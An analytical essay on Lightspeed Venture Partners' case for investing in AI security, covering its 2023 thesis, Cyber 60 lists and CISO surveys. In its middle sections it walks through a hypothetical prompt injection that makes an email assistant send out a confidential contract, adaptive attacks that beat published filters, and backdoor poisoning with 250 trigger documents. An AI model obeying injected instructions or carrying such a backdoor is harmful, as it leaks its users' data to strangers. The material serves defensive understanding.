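# Lightspeed Venture Partners' published case for investing in AI security

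## What has Lightspeed published on AI security, and what is its main argument?

Lightspeed Venture Partners is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. It buys shares in young private companies and makes money when they go public or are sold. The firm has helped build more than 500 companies and manages $28.2 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Lightspeed Venture Partners*. Its security investments date back to at least 2012, when it invested in Zscaler. According to its own timeline, it led Netskope's second funding round in April 2013. Both companies protect staff who work with online software. In 2014 Lightspeed backed Rubrik, which protects and restores company data. By the time Rubrik went public, Lightspeed had invested $362 million in it and held 23.9% of the votes. Lightspeed also owns a stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

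Since September 2023, Lightspeed's partners have argued that AI systems need their own security products. They first made the case in an essay, "Securing AI Is The Next Big Platform Opportunity". Lightspeed later began compiling the Cyber 60, an annual list of 60 private cybersecurity companies, with the magazine Fortune. Fortune (2026) released the fourth list on 28 October 2026. With the list, Lightspeed has published a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who buy most security products in large companies. The firm also publishes investment announcements, in which a partner explains why it has invested in a particular company.

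The partners write about two businesses that are easy to confuse. Security for AI means protecting AI models, their data and the agents built on them (AI systems that take actions through software tools) from attack or misuse. AI for security means using AI to defend ordinary computer systems, such as by having a model sort the alarms from a company's monitoring software. A customer can need one without the other. A hospital that has never deployed a chatbot may still want help with its alarms. A shop whose agent issues refunds has to stop strangers from talking the agent into one, whether or not its security staff use AI.

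### Why a venture firm publishes its thesis

An investment thesis explains where an investor expects valuable companies to appear, and why. A venture firm has reason to publish its thesis, even though rivals can read it, because the firm depends on founders coming to it early, and they can learn from the thesis which ideas it will consider. The 2023 essay closes with an invitation to get in touch. Lightspeed's *Cyber60*, the report that accompanied the first list, includes an email address for any "builder using AI" who wants to work with the firm.

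A thesis also helps companies that the firm has already invested in. Lightspeed invested in Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents, in 2024. In March 2025, Straiker put its *Investor Thesis* (2025) on its website. In it, Lightspeed partner Arif Janmohamed calls AI-native security "the next frontier in Cyber" and says the firm had waited for the right team until it found Straiker. An invitation to talk to Straiker's staff appears below his words. The text is thus both a market forecast and an advertisement for one company in that market. The forecast may still be right, but Lightspeed gains if customers and later investors believe it.

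It is a little unclear whose forecast this is. Under an essay on Anthropic, Lightspeed states that the views are the authors' and do not necessarily represent the firm's. Under *The 2025-26 Cyber 60 Is Here* (2025), which announces the third list, Lightspeed states more firmly that the views belong to individual staff and "are not the views of Lightspeed or its affiliates". But the full report behind that announcement, Lightspeed's *Cyber60 CISO Survey* (2025), covers the same five market areas and has a notice that describes certain statements as the "opinions and beliefs of Lightspeed". The essays are therefore best read as the opinions of the partners who wrote them, and the annual reports as the firm's.

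### The argument of September 2023

Guru Chahal wrote Lightspeed's *Securing AI Is The Next Big Platform Opportunity* (2023). His Lightspeed staff profile, *Guru Chahal*, lists the essay among his articles, and his newsletter, *Zero To PMF and beyond*, ran it under his name with the same date, 12 September 2023. Chahal had first-hand experience of the history he appeals to in the essay. He joined Lightspeed in 2012 and worked on the Zscaler investment, left to help found the networking company Avi Networks, and returned after VMware bought Avi in 2019.

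Chahal begins by noting that each new building block in computing brings its own security problems, and that companies emerge to solve them. When businesses moved to online software, their data left the office network, and a market appeared for cloud access security brokers, which are checkpoints between employees and the online services they use. He names Netskope and Zscaler as the companies of that period. When businesses began renting computing power in the public cloud, they needed tools to scan their cloud accounts for unsafe settings, and Wiz grew by selling them. AI is another such building block, so he expects "a new category of platforms to secure AI".

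Chahal then argues that AI brings new problems. A company that trains a model may expose the training data, or an intruder may alter that data and make the model's predictions less accurate. Outsiders may manipulate a public-facing model into approving a fraudulent loan. Chahal names six threats: prompt injection (text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions), poisoned training data, data leakage (the exposure of confidential information through a model's training data, inputs or outputs), insecure code written by a model, reputational damage and copyright violation. He calls all six "attack vectors", but a model can insult a customer or reproduce a protected image without any attacker being involved. His market is therefore wider than security in the usual sense, and the obvious remedy for some of these problems is legal advice or a better model.

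Lightspeed's essay has one piece of evidence for demand, and it is slight. At an event in New York, the firm asked roughly 200 IT decision makers whether they had blocked ChatGPT, and "a number of hands went up". Chahal takes this as a sign of how fast the subject had reached executives who would have left it to specialists a year earlier. He also points to the European Union's AI Act and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation whose ATLAS framework catalogues attacks on AI systems. He expects governments to influence what AI security companies have to build.

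After the threats, Chahal covers products, which he arranges in four layers. Encryption and access controls protect the data; obfuscation and watermarking protect the model; request validation and API security protect users' prompts; and firewalls and intrusion detection protect the underlying machines. Companies had bought encryption, access controls, firewalls and intrusion detection from vendors they already knew for many years before 2023, though Chahal presents all this as a layer "that will require new tools". Newcomers had the most room in the model layer and parts of the prompt layer.

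Chahal seems aware of the difficulty, because he ends with hard questions for founders. He asks who inside a company cares most about AI security (engineers, the security team or the compliance staff), who decides on the purchase, what a firewall for a language model would look like, and where it would fit among the company's other tools. His most pointed question is why a company's existing firewalls and data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive files leaving the network, would not be enough when an employee uploads confidential data to ChatGPT.

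He leaves the questions open, which limits how much the essay establishes. Beyond the historical pattern, its argument depends on inferring that a new risk will lead to a new kind of product and that new companies will make money from that product. A founder who could not explain why existing tools fail would have identified a real risk but would have no product to sell.

### Testing the platform analogy

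The historical half of the argument has held up well since 2023. Oreskovic (2025) reported in *AI is the common threat—and the secret sauce—for security startups* that Netskope raised more than $900 million when it listed on the Nasdaq in September 2025, and that Google acquired Wiz for $32 billion. Two of the three companies Chahal named have thus produced very large returns since he wrote, and the third, Zscaler, was already public.

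Other investors draw the same lesson. In *The Next $100B Cybersecurity Opportunity* (2025), published the day after Google announced the Wiz deal, Menlo Ventures argues that the internet, mobile and cloud computing each produced a new wave of market leaders, and that AI is next. In *Investing in Wiz*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) matches security companies to shifts in the market, from Splunk in 2003 to Wiz in 2019. Their agreement adds less support than it might seem to, since all three firms draw on much the same short list of famous successes.

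That list is the argument's weak point, because all three companies on it succeeded and Lightspeed had backed them all before Chahal wrote. They show that security companies built for a new platform can become very valuable, but a founder, or an investor choosing among dozens of founders, can't judge the odds from them. Estimating those odds would require counting every start-up founded to secure online software or the cloud, including those that closed or sold cheaply.

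Lightspeed may also be investing too early. a16z dates the launch of Amazon's public cloud to 2006 and Wiz's product to 2019, thirteen years later. If AI security took as long to produce a leader, that company might not exist yet, and Lightspeed's early investments could fail even if the firm is right about the category.

Established vendors are the larger problem for the analogy, as the cloud period shows. *The future of security in the cloud*, published by another venture firm, Peak XV, describes how quickly they reacted when customers began to worry about cloud settings. Palo Alto Networks introduced its own product, Check Point bought the start-up Dome9, and CrowdStrike, Tenable and Zscaler brought out cloud suites that they could sell to their existing customers. Chahal's essay presents Zscaler as a newcomer created by one platform shift, but it was an incumbent by the next. Successful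 newcomers don't always stay independent, either. In September 2023, the month of Chahal's essay, Cisco announced that it would buy Splunk for $28 billion, a deal Fortune cited as a sign that older technology vendors were racing to add security tools.

Wiz grew to be worth $32 billion despite this competition, so incumbents do not always win, but they have moved early on AI. Protect AI, a start-up that secures AI models and applications, was on the first two Cyber 60 lists. By January 2026 its former chief executive was leading AI security at Palo Alto Networks, according to that company's podcast *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Oreskovic reported that Cato Networks, a network security company in Lightspeed's portfolio, bought the AI security start-up Aim Security in September 2025.

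Lightspeed can profit if a start-up it has backed grows into an independent platform, if a larger company buys that start-up, or if Netskope or Cato sells AI features to existing customers. When Netskope listed, Lightspeed wrote that the company's early vision for the cloud "perfectly positions" it for the AI era, which is close to the case for the incumbent. The difference between these outcomes matters in judging the thesis, because the history makes it likely that companies will spend money on securing AI but leaves open whether they will spend it on separate platforms, as Chahal predicted.

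### How the map of the market changed

Lightspeed published a new report on the investment opportunity every year from 2023 to 2025. The second, *Cyber60 CISO Survey* (2024), accompanied the Cyber60 list that Fortune (2024) introduced on 30 October 2024. The third came out on 30 October 2025.

| Date | Areas Lightspeed named |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Four layers: data; model; prompt and inference; system |
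| December 2023 | Eight areas: six established ones, such as cloud infrastructure and identity management, plus "AI for Security" and "Security for AI" |
| October 2024 | Eight areas: the same six, plus "securing AI applications" and "securing AI infrastructure" |
| October 2025 | Five areas: AI governance and policy automation; security workforce augmentation; threat detection for non-human identities; AI discovery and shadow AI management; AI supply chain security |

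The headings in the first Cyber 60 report separate the two businesses most clearly. But under "Security for AI", Lightspeed included both CISOs' worries about attacks on AI systems and their worries about attackers who use AI. Those attackers can also threaten companies that have no AI of their own, for example with AI-written phishing emails.

In 2024 Lightspeed changed the headings but kept much of the text beneath them. Under "Securing AI applications", which sounds like security for AI, it cites the share of CISOs who want to adopt AI tools and Chahal's remark that AI-native security products may be the greatest opportunity of the era. A year earlier, both the survey question and the remark had appeared under "AI for Security". The evidence therefore doesn't show that the firm had turned towards protecting AI systems, although the headings alone suggest that it had, and that it had begun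 to divide that market more finely.

The 2025 map is a substantial revision. One of its five areas, workforce augmentation, applies AI to security work through automated assistants that investigate alarms for overstretched analysts. The other four mostly concern the security of AI itself. Governance covers setting and enforcing rules for AI use. Non-human identities are the accounts, keys and tokens that software, including AI agents, uses to access other systems. Shadow AI refers to AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval or knowledge. The supply chain consists of the outside models, datasets and code from which a company builds its AI products.

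Lightspeed again blurred the line between using AI for security and protecting AI itself when it sorted companies into these areas. It put Doppel and Adaptive under shadow AI, although the report describes Doppel as a defence against impersonation and fraud and Adaptive as training against phishing. It put WitnessAI under governance, although that company's entry does mention detecting shadow AI. It put XBOW, which uses AI to run test attacks on ordinary software, under the AI supply chain. Chahal told Oreskovic that the 2025 list was "wall-to-wall focused on AI and on enabling the safe use of AI", which could describe both businesses. A year later, *The attackers are winning* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Cyber 60 founders think AI is giving hackers the upper hand. Their view is a strong reason to buy AI for security, but it is little evidence of demand for products that protect AI models.

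The 2025 map's five areas do not include prompt security, which was its own layer in 2023, and this change bears directly on Chahal's essay. But Lightspeed still asked CISOs about prompt injection in the 2025 survey and counted model firewalls among the tools they might evaluate.

The firm gives no reason for the omission. The most likely reason is that the two maps divide the market differently. In 2023 Chahal followed the parts of an AI system, from the training data down to the machines. In 2025 Lightspeed looked for areas where CISOs' complaints matched products that start-ups were building, and CISOs complain about unclear responsibility, missing staff and tools they cannot see. If that is the reason, the new map is a late answer to Chahal's question about who buys. Another possible explanation, which would be worse for the thesis, is that checking prompts has become one function inside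 larger products, as Chahal hinted when he asked about existing firewalls. Straiker's product tests AI agents by attacking them and defends them while they run, and Lightspeed's decision to put the company under supply chain security fits either explanation.

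## How do the risks work, and what products does the firm propose?

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to deal with the morning's email. The assistant can read the inbox, search the company's shared drive and send messages. In one email, a stranger makes an ordinary sales enquiry, then writes that under a new company policy, assistants must send the current supplier contract to an outside address for validation before they answer any mail. The assistant finds the contract, sends it and goes on to the next email, and the worker may never notice.

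The assistant followed a stranger's instructions and used access that the company had given it, so the stranger didn't need to steal a password or break into a server. Lightspeed proposes products that might have prevented this at several points: a filter on the incoming email, a check on the outgoing file, an account with narrower access for the assistant, and a check on where the model came from.

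### Prompt injection

The note works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the worker's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also text, and the model has only learned to give some of them more weight. Database programs had a similar weakness until programmers learned to send commands and data separately, but language models have no equally firm separation.

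In its 2023 essay, Lightspeed illustrates the risk with a Stanford researcher who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its operating instructions and then changed them. The attacker in that case was the user, whereas in the email example the user is the victim and the attacker never uses the assistant directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" for a user working against the developer's intentions and "prompt injection" for an outsider working against the user's. Once an assistant can send files, the outsider is the greater worry for a company, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can attempt an attack.

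Lightspeed's portfolio includes two kinds of product for this, guardrails and red teaming. A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Virtue AI, whose $30 million funding Lightspeed co-led, sells both. According to SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI raises $30M in funding for its AI safety tools* (2025), Virtue AI's VirtueRed software runs more than 100 attack algorithms against a customer's application, including prompt injections, and VirtueGuard blocks harmful output from models in use. Virtue AI advertises its text guardrail as more than 30 times faster than a popular free alternative. Customers care about delay, but speed doesn't show whether the filter would have stopped the note.

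Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested how well twelve published defences hold up against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks write a hostile text, run it against the defended system, score the result and use the score to write a better version. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on some of the defences against prompt injection.

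| Defence | Method | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Have a separate model classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
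| MELON | Run the agent again on a harmless task and flag any action it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, and MetaSecAlign 2%, so buyers learned very little from this older style of test. The third row includes a detector from Protect AI, a former Cyber 60 company.

The attacks that fooled the filters often looked mundane. In one, the attackers told the assistant that company policy required it to log each calendar change by deleting a tracking file. Filters have trouble with such a sentence because it could be a genuine rule at one company and an attack at another. A stricter filter will also block more ordinary mail. Combining several filters did not help. Against MELON, the attackers added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions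 above it, so the second run looked harmless.

These percentages don't predict how often a real company would lose a contract, because the automated attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger sending email usually gets no such feedback. But the human contestants broke every defence they faced, even with limited information. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. They did not test Virtue AI's or Straiker's products, which might do better, but after these results a buyer should want evidence from people who tried hard to break them.

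The same experiments also show the limits of automated red teaming. On a selected subset of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. A tool like VirtueRed is therefore worth running because it can find real weaknesses, but a clean report shows only that the attacks it tried failed.

A company can instead limit what the assistant can do after reading the note. Ordinary software between the model and its tools could refuse to send files to any address the worker hasn't approved. A stricter design uses the worker's request to fix the list of actions before the model reads any mail. The email can then supply material for a reply but can't add an action. Neither rule depends on recognising hostile wording, so rephrasing the note doesn't help the attacker.

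Such limits conflict with requests like "do what Anna asks in her email", where the worker wants the email to decide the actions. People who must approve every message also soon approve without reading. And the limits don't protect the content of the assistant's answers, so a hostile email could still make it report a false bank account number in a summary. One of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues worked in a similar way. It redefined the terms of a sorting task so that the model gave answers in the right format with the wrong meaning. They tested no design that restricts an agent's actions in advance, although five of them had co-written a paper from the same year, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their figures are strong evidence against relying on filters, but do not measure how much better the alternative would do.

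Lightspeed has also argued for fixed rules over a model's judgement, though for a different product. Its *Adding a Security Layer to the AI Coding Stack* (2026) promotes AURI, a tool from its portfolio company Endor Labs that checks code written by AI agents. The firm argues that a security check must give the same result every time, and that models are unacceptable because they can answer the same prompt differently twice. Yet it has also invested in Straiker and Virtue AI, which use models as guards. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because programming code suits exact analysis much better than email does. Still, a customer could fairly ask whether any guardrail the firm backs gives the same result every time.

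### Data leakage

Chahal's essay gives two examples of data leakage: early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, revealed API keys (passwords that programs use), and ChatGPT "leaked internal source code" that Samsung engineers had uploaded. These are different kinds of failure, and an agent with wide access adds a third.

The Copilot example concerns memorisation. A model learns by predicting its training text, and it sometimes learns a passage so exactly that a suitable prompt makes it repeat the passage word for word. The main remedy is to remove keys and personal details from the data before training. After training, developers can test whether the model reproduces secrets, which is one of the checks SiliconANGLE describes in VirtueRed, but such a test finds only the secrets that its prompts happen to bring out.

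Samsung's exposure began when its engineers pasted the code, because another company then held it under whatever terms applied to the account. The code could reach a different customer through the model only if the provider trained on it and the trained model repeated it. A firm can lose control of a secret without either step, so testing the model's outputs would miss the original mistake.

In the email example, the assistant retrieved the contract from the shared drive and sent it out. No employee pasted the contract anywhere, and it didn't have to be in anyone's training data. The same wide access can cause a leak inside the company if the assistant answers a junior employee's question using a salary file that only managers should see.

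These differences partly answer Chahal's question about why existing data loss prevention would not be enough. Such software checks outgoing data for recognisable material, such as card numbers, files with a confidential label or passages that match a stored document. If an employee uploads a labelled file to ChatGPT from an office laptop, a well-configured tool can stop it. The tool is less likely to catch the main points if the employee retypes them, and it can't monitor a personal phone. Data that a model has memorised comes out of the model provider's computers, where the customer's tool isn't installed. An agent that runs in a cloud service may pass files directly to another cloud service without crossing the office network.

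Lightspeed's 2025 survey report proposes tools that list the AI services employees use, controls in the browser, and data loss prevention built for AI. Browser controls address the Samsung case because they can act on pasted text before it leaves the browser. They add little when an agent works without a browser. An existing vendor could probably extend its product to cover Chahal's example, an upload to ChatGPT. Agents make a better case for a new product, because it would have to judge whether a particular file should go to a particular recipient for a particular task. Sending the contract to the supplier's lawyer, for example, might be proper. Neither the 2023 essay nor the 2025 report gives a measurement of how much leakage any such product prevents.

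### Agent permissions

The assistant logs in to the mail server and the shared drive with either its own credentials or the worker's. If it uses its own, it has a non-human identity, which the company has to create, supervise and eventually delete. In its 2025 report, Lightspeed argues that identity systems were designed for people, and that AI agents and other automated accounts have outgrown them. In an essay on its investment in the login company Descope, Lightspeed (2025) makes the broader claim that every exchange between a person and a machine, or between two machines, needs a trusted layer of identity and permissions.

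In the report, Lightspeed calls this opportunity identity threat detection and response, meaning software that looks for signs of account misuse. It lists products that map which identities can reach which systems, flag unusual logins between machines, and change an agent's permissions according to its behaviour. When it announced the 2025 list, Lightspeed placed two of its own investments, Clutch and P0 Security, in this group, though they take different approaches to the problem.

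Clutch concentrates on finding and watching the accounts, since a company can't restrict an assistant's key if nobody knows that the key exists. Lightspeed's portfolio page, *Clutch*, describes a product that shows a customer all its non-human identities, in the cloud and on its own machines, manages them from creation to deletion and detects threats in real time. Lightspeed has backed the company since 2024.

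P0 Security focuses on reducing what each account can do. SiliconANGLE's *P0 Security raises $15M to enhance identity governance and access management* (2024) describes a product that gives people or machines powerful access only briefly, when they need it. P0 claims that its system replaces "standing privilege", the powerful access an account keeps while idle, including for a customer's own AI agents.

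This draws on two older security practices. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its current task. A short-lived credential is a key that stops working after a set time. In the email example, the company might issue the assistant a key that lets it read new messages and save draft replies for the next ten minutes, but not open the shared drive or send anything. The model still follows the hostile note and tries to fetch the contract, but the theft fails because the key does not give it access to the drive.

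The assistant can still read the inbox, so a hostile note could make it copy a line from another message into a draft, and the worker might send the draft without checking it. The key's expiry time doesn't prevent this, because the attack happens while the key is valid. It does help if an intruder copies the key and tries to use it the next day.

Detection has a similar limit. Software can flag an assistant's first attempt to open the contracts folder. But if the assistant sends contracts to lawyers every day, sending one to a thief looks normal and takes only seconds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The identity system correctly confirms which assistant is requesting the file, but it cannot establish that a stranger prompted the request.

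Narrow access is also harder to define for open-ended tasks. "Draft replies to today's mail" translates easily into permissions, but "Sort out the dispute with our supplier" might need old emails, invoices, contracts and the right to write to several outsiders, and nobody knows in advance which. If the company grants all of that to avoid interruptions, it restores most of the access the attacker wanted. Lightspeed proposes permissions that change with an agent's behaviour to address this, but does not explain in its report how software should tell a legitimate new step from one induced by an attacker.

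### The model supply chain

The company in the example probably bought or downloaded its assistant's model rather than training it. The model's developer gathered training text from the web. An attacker can poison a dataset by adding examples that teach a model bad behaviour. An attacker can also alter a finished model before the customer downloads it, or hide a harmful program in the file that holds it.

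On dataset poisoning, Chahal writes that "researchers at Cornell" showed in March 2023 how to corrupt common training datasets cheaply. The paper that fits his description is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which dates from February. The researchers worked at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Robust Intelligence, and none listed Cornell as an affiliation. Cornell ran the online archive where researchers in this field post their papers, which may explain the mistake.

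More importantly, Chahal describes an adversary who "gains access" to the training data, and his first remedy is encryption and access control, but Carlini and colleagues needed no such access. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put up a different picture. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, a share that earlier work had found sufficient for some attacks. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Securing the developer's own storage doesn't prevent this, because the developer downloads the replaced pictures itself.

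Their other attack used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before the copying program reaches it. The false text then stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the live page. The researchers knew of no real attack of either kind at the time.

Researchers were less sure how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier studies had measured it as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because they train on more data, so an attacker would have to poison more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models, ranging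 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, which would make a model produce nonsense when it met the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, when they taught a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Success still depended on the number of poisoned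 examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The result makes poisoning look much more practical, but it doesn't demonstrate a working attack on a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they note that earlier findings on this are inconclusive.

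Lightspeed's proposals for this area include provenance and integrity checks, which record where a model or dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. This is close to the right remedy for the lapsed web addresses, because if the dataset's makers publish a hash of each original picture, a substitute will not match. By the time Carlini and colleagues published, six of the ten datasets had adopted their recommended check. The check can be a nuisance, because a website that merely resizes a picture also changes its hash, and the user loses a good example.

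A hash taken after the poisoning offers no protection, because it would be computed from the Wikipedia copy with the false text in it. Similarly, a signature on a finished model proves that the file is the one the publisher released, which stops an impostor from swapping it. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on 250 bad documents, the poisoned model still carries a valid signature. Provenance records can then help a developer trace which models used a dataset that later proved bad.

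That leaves testing the model's behaviour. Virtue AI warns of data poisoning, among other threats, according to SecurityWeek's *Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks*, and its red-teaming software could look for the effects. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned during fine-tuning scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and behaved properly even when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it. The developer is better placed than the customer to detect poisoning, because it can inspect the training data as well as the model.

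If someone had planted such a backdoor in the email assistant, an innocuous phrase in a message could make it send out the latest contract. The email would contain no instruction for a filter to catch. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to teach such a complicated action, and Souly and colleagues leave the question to future work. The narrow key would still protect the contract, because the shared drive would refuse the model's request whatever had caused it.

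## How well does the evidence support a separate AI security market?

A company worried about its email assistant can buy protection from a start-up, turn on a feature from a security vendor it already uses, or give the assistant less access and buy nothing. Only the first choice creates the market Chahal predicted. Lightspeed's evidence that companies will make that choice comes from its surveys and the start-ups on its Cyber 60 lists.

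### The 2025 survey

Wakefield Research, a polling firm, ran the 2025 survey for Lightspeed from 29 July to 6 August. It invited CISOs by email, and 200 answered online. All worked in the United States at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the results are weak evidence about smaller companies or other countries.

Lightspeed gives a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points, which follows from the sample size of 200. For a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 0.069. This covers only random sampling error. The true error could be larger if CISOs who worry about AI were more likely to answer an email about it.

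One survey question bears directly on Chahal's thesis. Respondents were asked whether their companies meant to adopt specialised AI-native products or consolidate their security into fewer platforms. About 106 (53%) chose specialised products and 94 (47%) chose consolidation. Given the margin of error, support for specialised products could be anywhere from 46% to 60%, so either option might have the majority. Even if companies were evenly divided, a random sample of 200 would show a gap at least this wide more than 40% of the time.

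Lightspeed accepts that the market is "nearly evenly divided", but Janmohamed says in the same report that the uncertainty creates an opportunity for founders. The firm has also interpreted quite different results as good for start-ups. In Lightspeed's first survey, 73% of CISOs had already moved to platforms, and Janmohamed said this had opened the way for new AI-first products. A year later, 50% told Lightspeed that consolidation was a top priority, and the firm saw a chance for start-ups to fill the gaps. The survey question can't test whether customers want start-ups' products if every answer is taken to favour start-ups.

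### Headlines and questions

Several of the 2025 headlines are stronger than the answers support. The left column below has quotes from Lightspeed's announcement of the third list, and the right column has the results from the full report.

| Announcement | Survey result |
|---|---|
| 75% "have already experienced AI-related security incidents" | 75% had experienced an incident or suspected one |
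| 91% "have detected AI-powered attacks" | The 91% includes CISOs who only suspected an incident |
| 16% "feel fully equipped to defend" | 16% were fully confident in their in-house AI security skills |
| 88% "plan to hire or reskill" within six months | 60% planned to; the rest of the 88% had already done so |
| "every single one" is funding AI security | All gave some share of their security budget to AI |

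Oreskovic's Fortune article, published the same day, kept the words "or suspect". The 16% figure also leaves out CISOs who were mostly confident. A company with modest in-house skills may also be well protected by a supplier.

The budget figure matters most for a market forecast because it concerns spending. The chart shows AI's share of the security budget, which could include spending on AI tools for security work as well as on protecting AI systems. But Tal Morgenstern, a Lightspeed partner, describes the 86% of companies that spend more than 5% as "allocating over 5% to AI security".

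Lightspeed similarly treats attackers' use of AI as evidence of demand for protecting AI. Its report argues that companies need identity tools for their own agents and offers as "validation" that 58% of CISOs expect attackers to use autonomous agents. Such a tool could help if an attacker's agent stole a key belonging to a customer's agent, but the attacker's agent might instead target a company that has no agents. Prompt injection, which targets AI systems, is also only fourth in the report's list of top threats, after AI-generated phishing and deepfakes, synthetic identity fraud, and malware or bots powered by language models.

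In the first survey, 85% of CISOs were concerned about attacks that use AI, but only 57% were concerned about attacks on AI systems. Only the second figure measures concern about what security for AI protects. The 28-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error. However, the survey dates from 2023, before many companies had agents with access to their files, and concern may well have grown since.

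The second survey can't show whether it did. Under the heading "Securing AI infrastructure", the 2024 report says 97% of CISOs worry about AI-powered attacks, but it gives no matching figure for attacks on AI systems. It also introduces its eight percentages as the share of CISOs who consider spending on each area important, but captions several as answers to other questions. The identity management figure, for instance, has a caption about cloud infrastructure. Even if all eight percentages do measure importance, they lie between 95% and 97%, so CISOs considered AI security about as important as the other areas, including insurance.

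The best survey evidence for Lightspeed's case is more modest. In 2025, 54% of the CISOs surveyed planned to evaluate secure platforms for running models within a year, and 49% planned to evaluate red-teaming tools for language models. Both kinds of product protect AI systems. Companies may not buy what they evaluate, but interest from about half of a group of large companies is a reasonable start for a new market.

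### What other surveys found

The investors, vendors and consultants who survey CISOs all have an interest in the results. For example, Zhang and Colby (2026) published findings from CISOs for a16z in *The New Security Agenda* on 28 October 2026, the day Fortune released the fourth Cyber 60. These groups' interests differ somewhat, so it still helps to compare their results.

Surveys by two venture firms disagree about how common AI attacks are. Team8's *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025) reported that one in four of more than 110 security leaders had experienced an AI-generated attack in the past year. In Lightspeed's survey, taken the same summer, 91% had at least detected AI-related attacks. The two firms asked about different things, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote a phishing email, so neither figure is much use for estimating sales.

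In a later survey by Check Point, a security vendor, 54% of respondents had experienced an AI-related security incident, and another 24% could not confirm either way because they lacked visibility, according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*. Shadow AI accounted for 41%, AI-generated content used in attacks for 37%, and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services for 32%. Shadow AI and data leaks arise from a company's own use of AI, so they support Lightspeed's case better than its own headline does. However, shadow AI includes employees trying unapproved chatbots, which does not necessarily cause harm.

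Many companies seem to be worried about AI security but have not yet bought much of it. ETR, a firm that surveys technology buyers, reported in March 2026 that AI security had overtaken cloud security as the top priority for large companies. Yet 20% of organisations had no security controls made for AI agents, and only 3% had deployed such controls broadly. The consulting firm BCG and its partner GLG surveyed 302 CISOs that month and concluded that most organisations had adopted few AI-specific controls, although BCG asked only 70 of them about those controls. Lightspeed would see these gaps as room for growth, but they could also mean that many companies are waiting for their current vendors to add the controls.

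Which of these explanations proves right may depend on security budgets. In Lightspeed's 2025 survey, 88% of CISOs expected larger security budgets over the following year. By September 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) described AI as the leading reason for new security spending, but budgets had barely grown. A CISO with a nearly flat budget has to cancel something to pay a new supplier, which makes a feature from an existing supplier more attractive. ETR likewise found that large budget increases were becoming rarer and that companies were adding vendors more slowly.

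### How Lightspeed chooses the Cyber 60

According to Fortune, Lightspeed collected the data for the first edition of the list, although the list looks like a second, independent source of evidence because Fortune publishes it and it draws on companies' financial results. Lightspeed surveyed more than 300 start-ups and sorted those that answered by annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of their subscriptions), using growth rates to break ties.

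For the 2025-26 edition, Lightspeed asked more than 500 start-ups for data, sorted them by revenue and growth, checked their figures and reviewed their businesses. Its partners also nominated companies based on their own research and conversations with CISOs they know. Fortune then reviewed and validated the final list. Fortune's review gives some protection against favouritism, but it may be fairly new, since Fortune's published method for the previous edition does not mention it.

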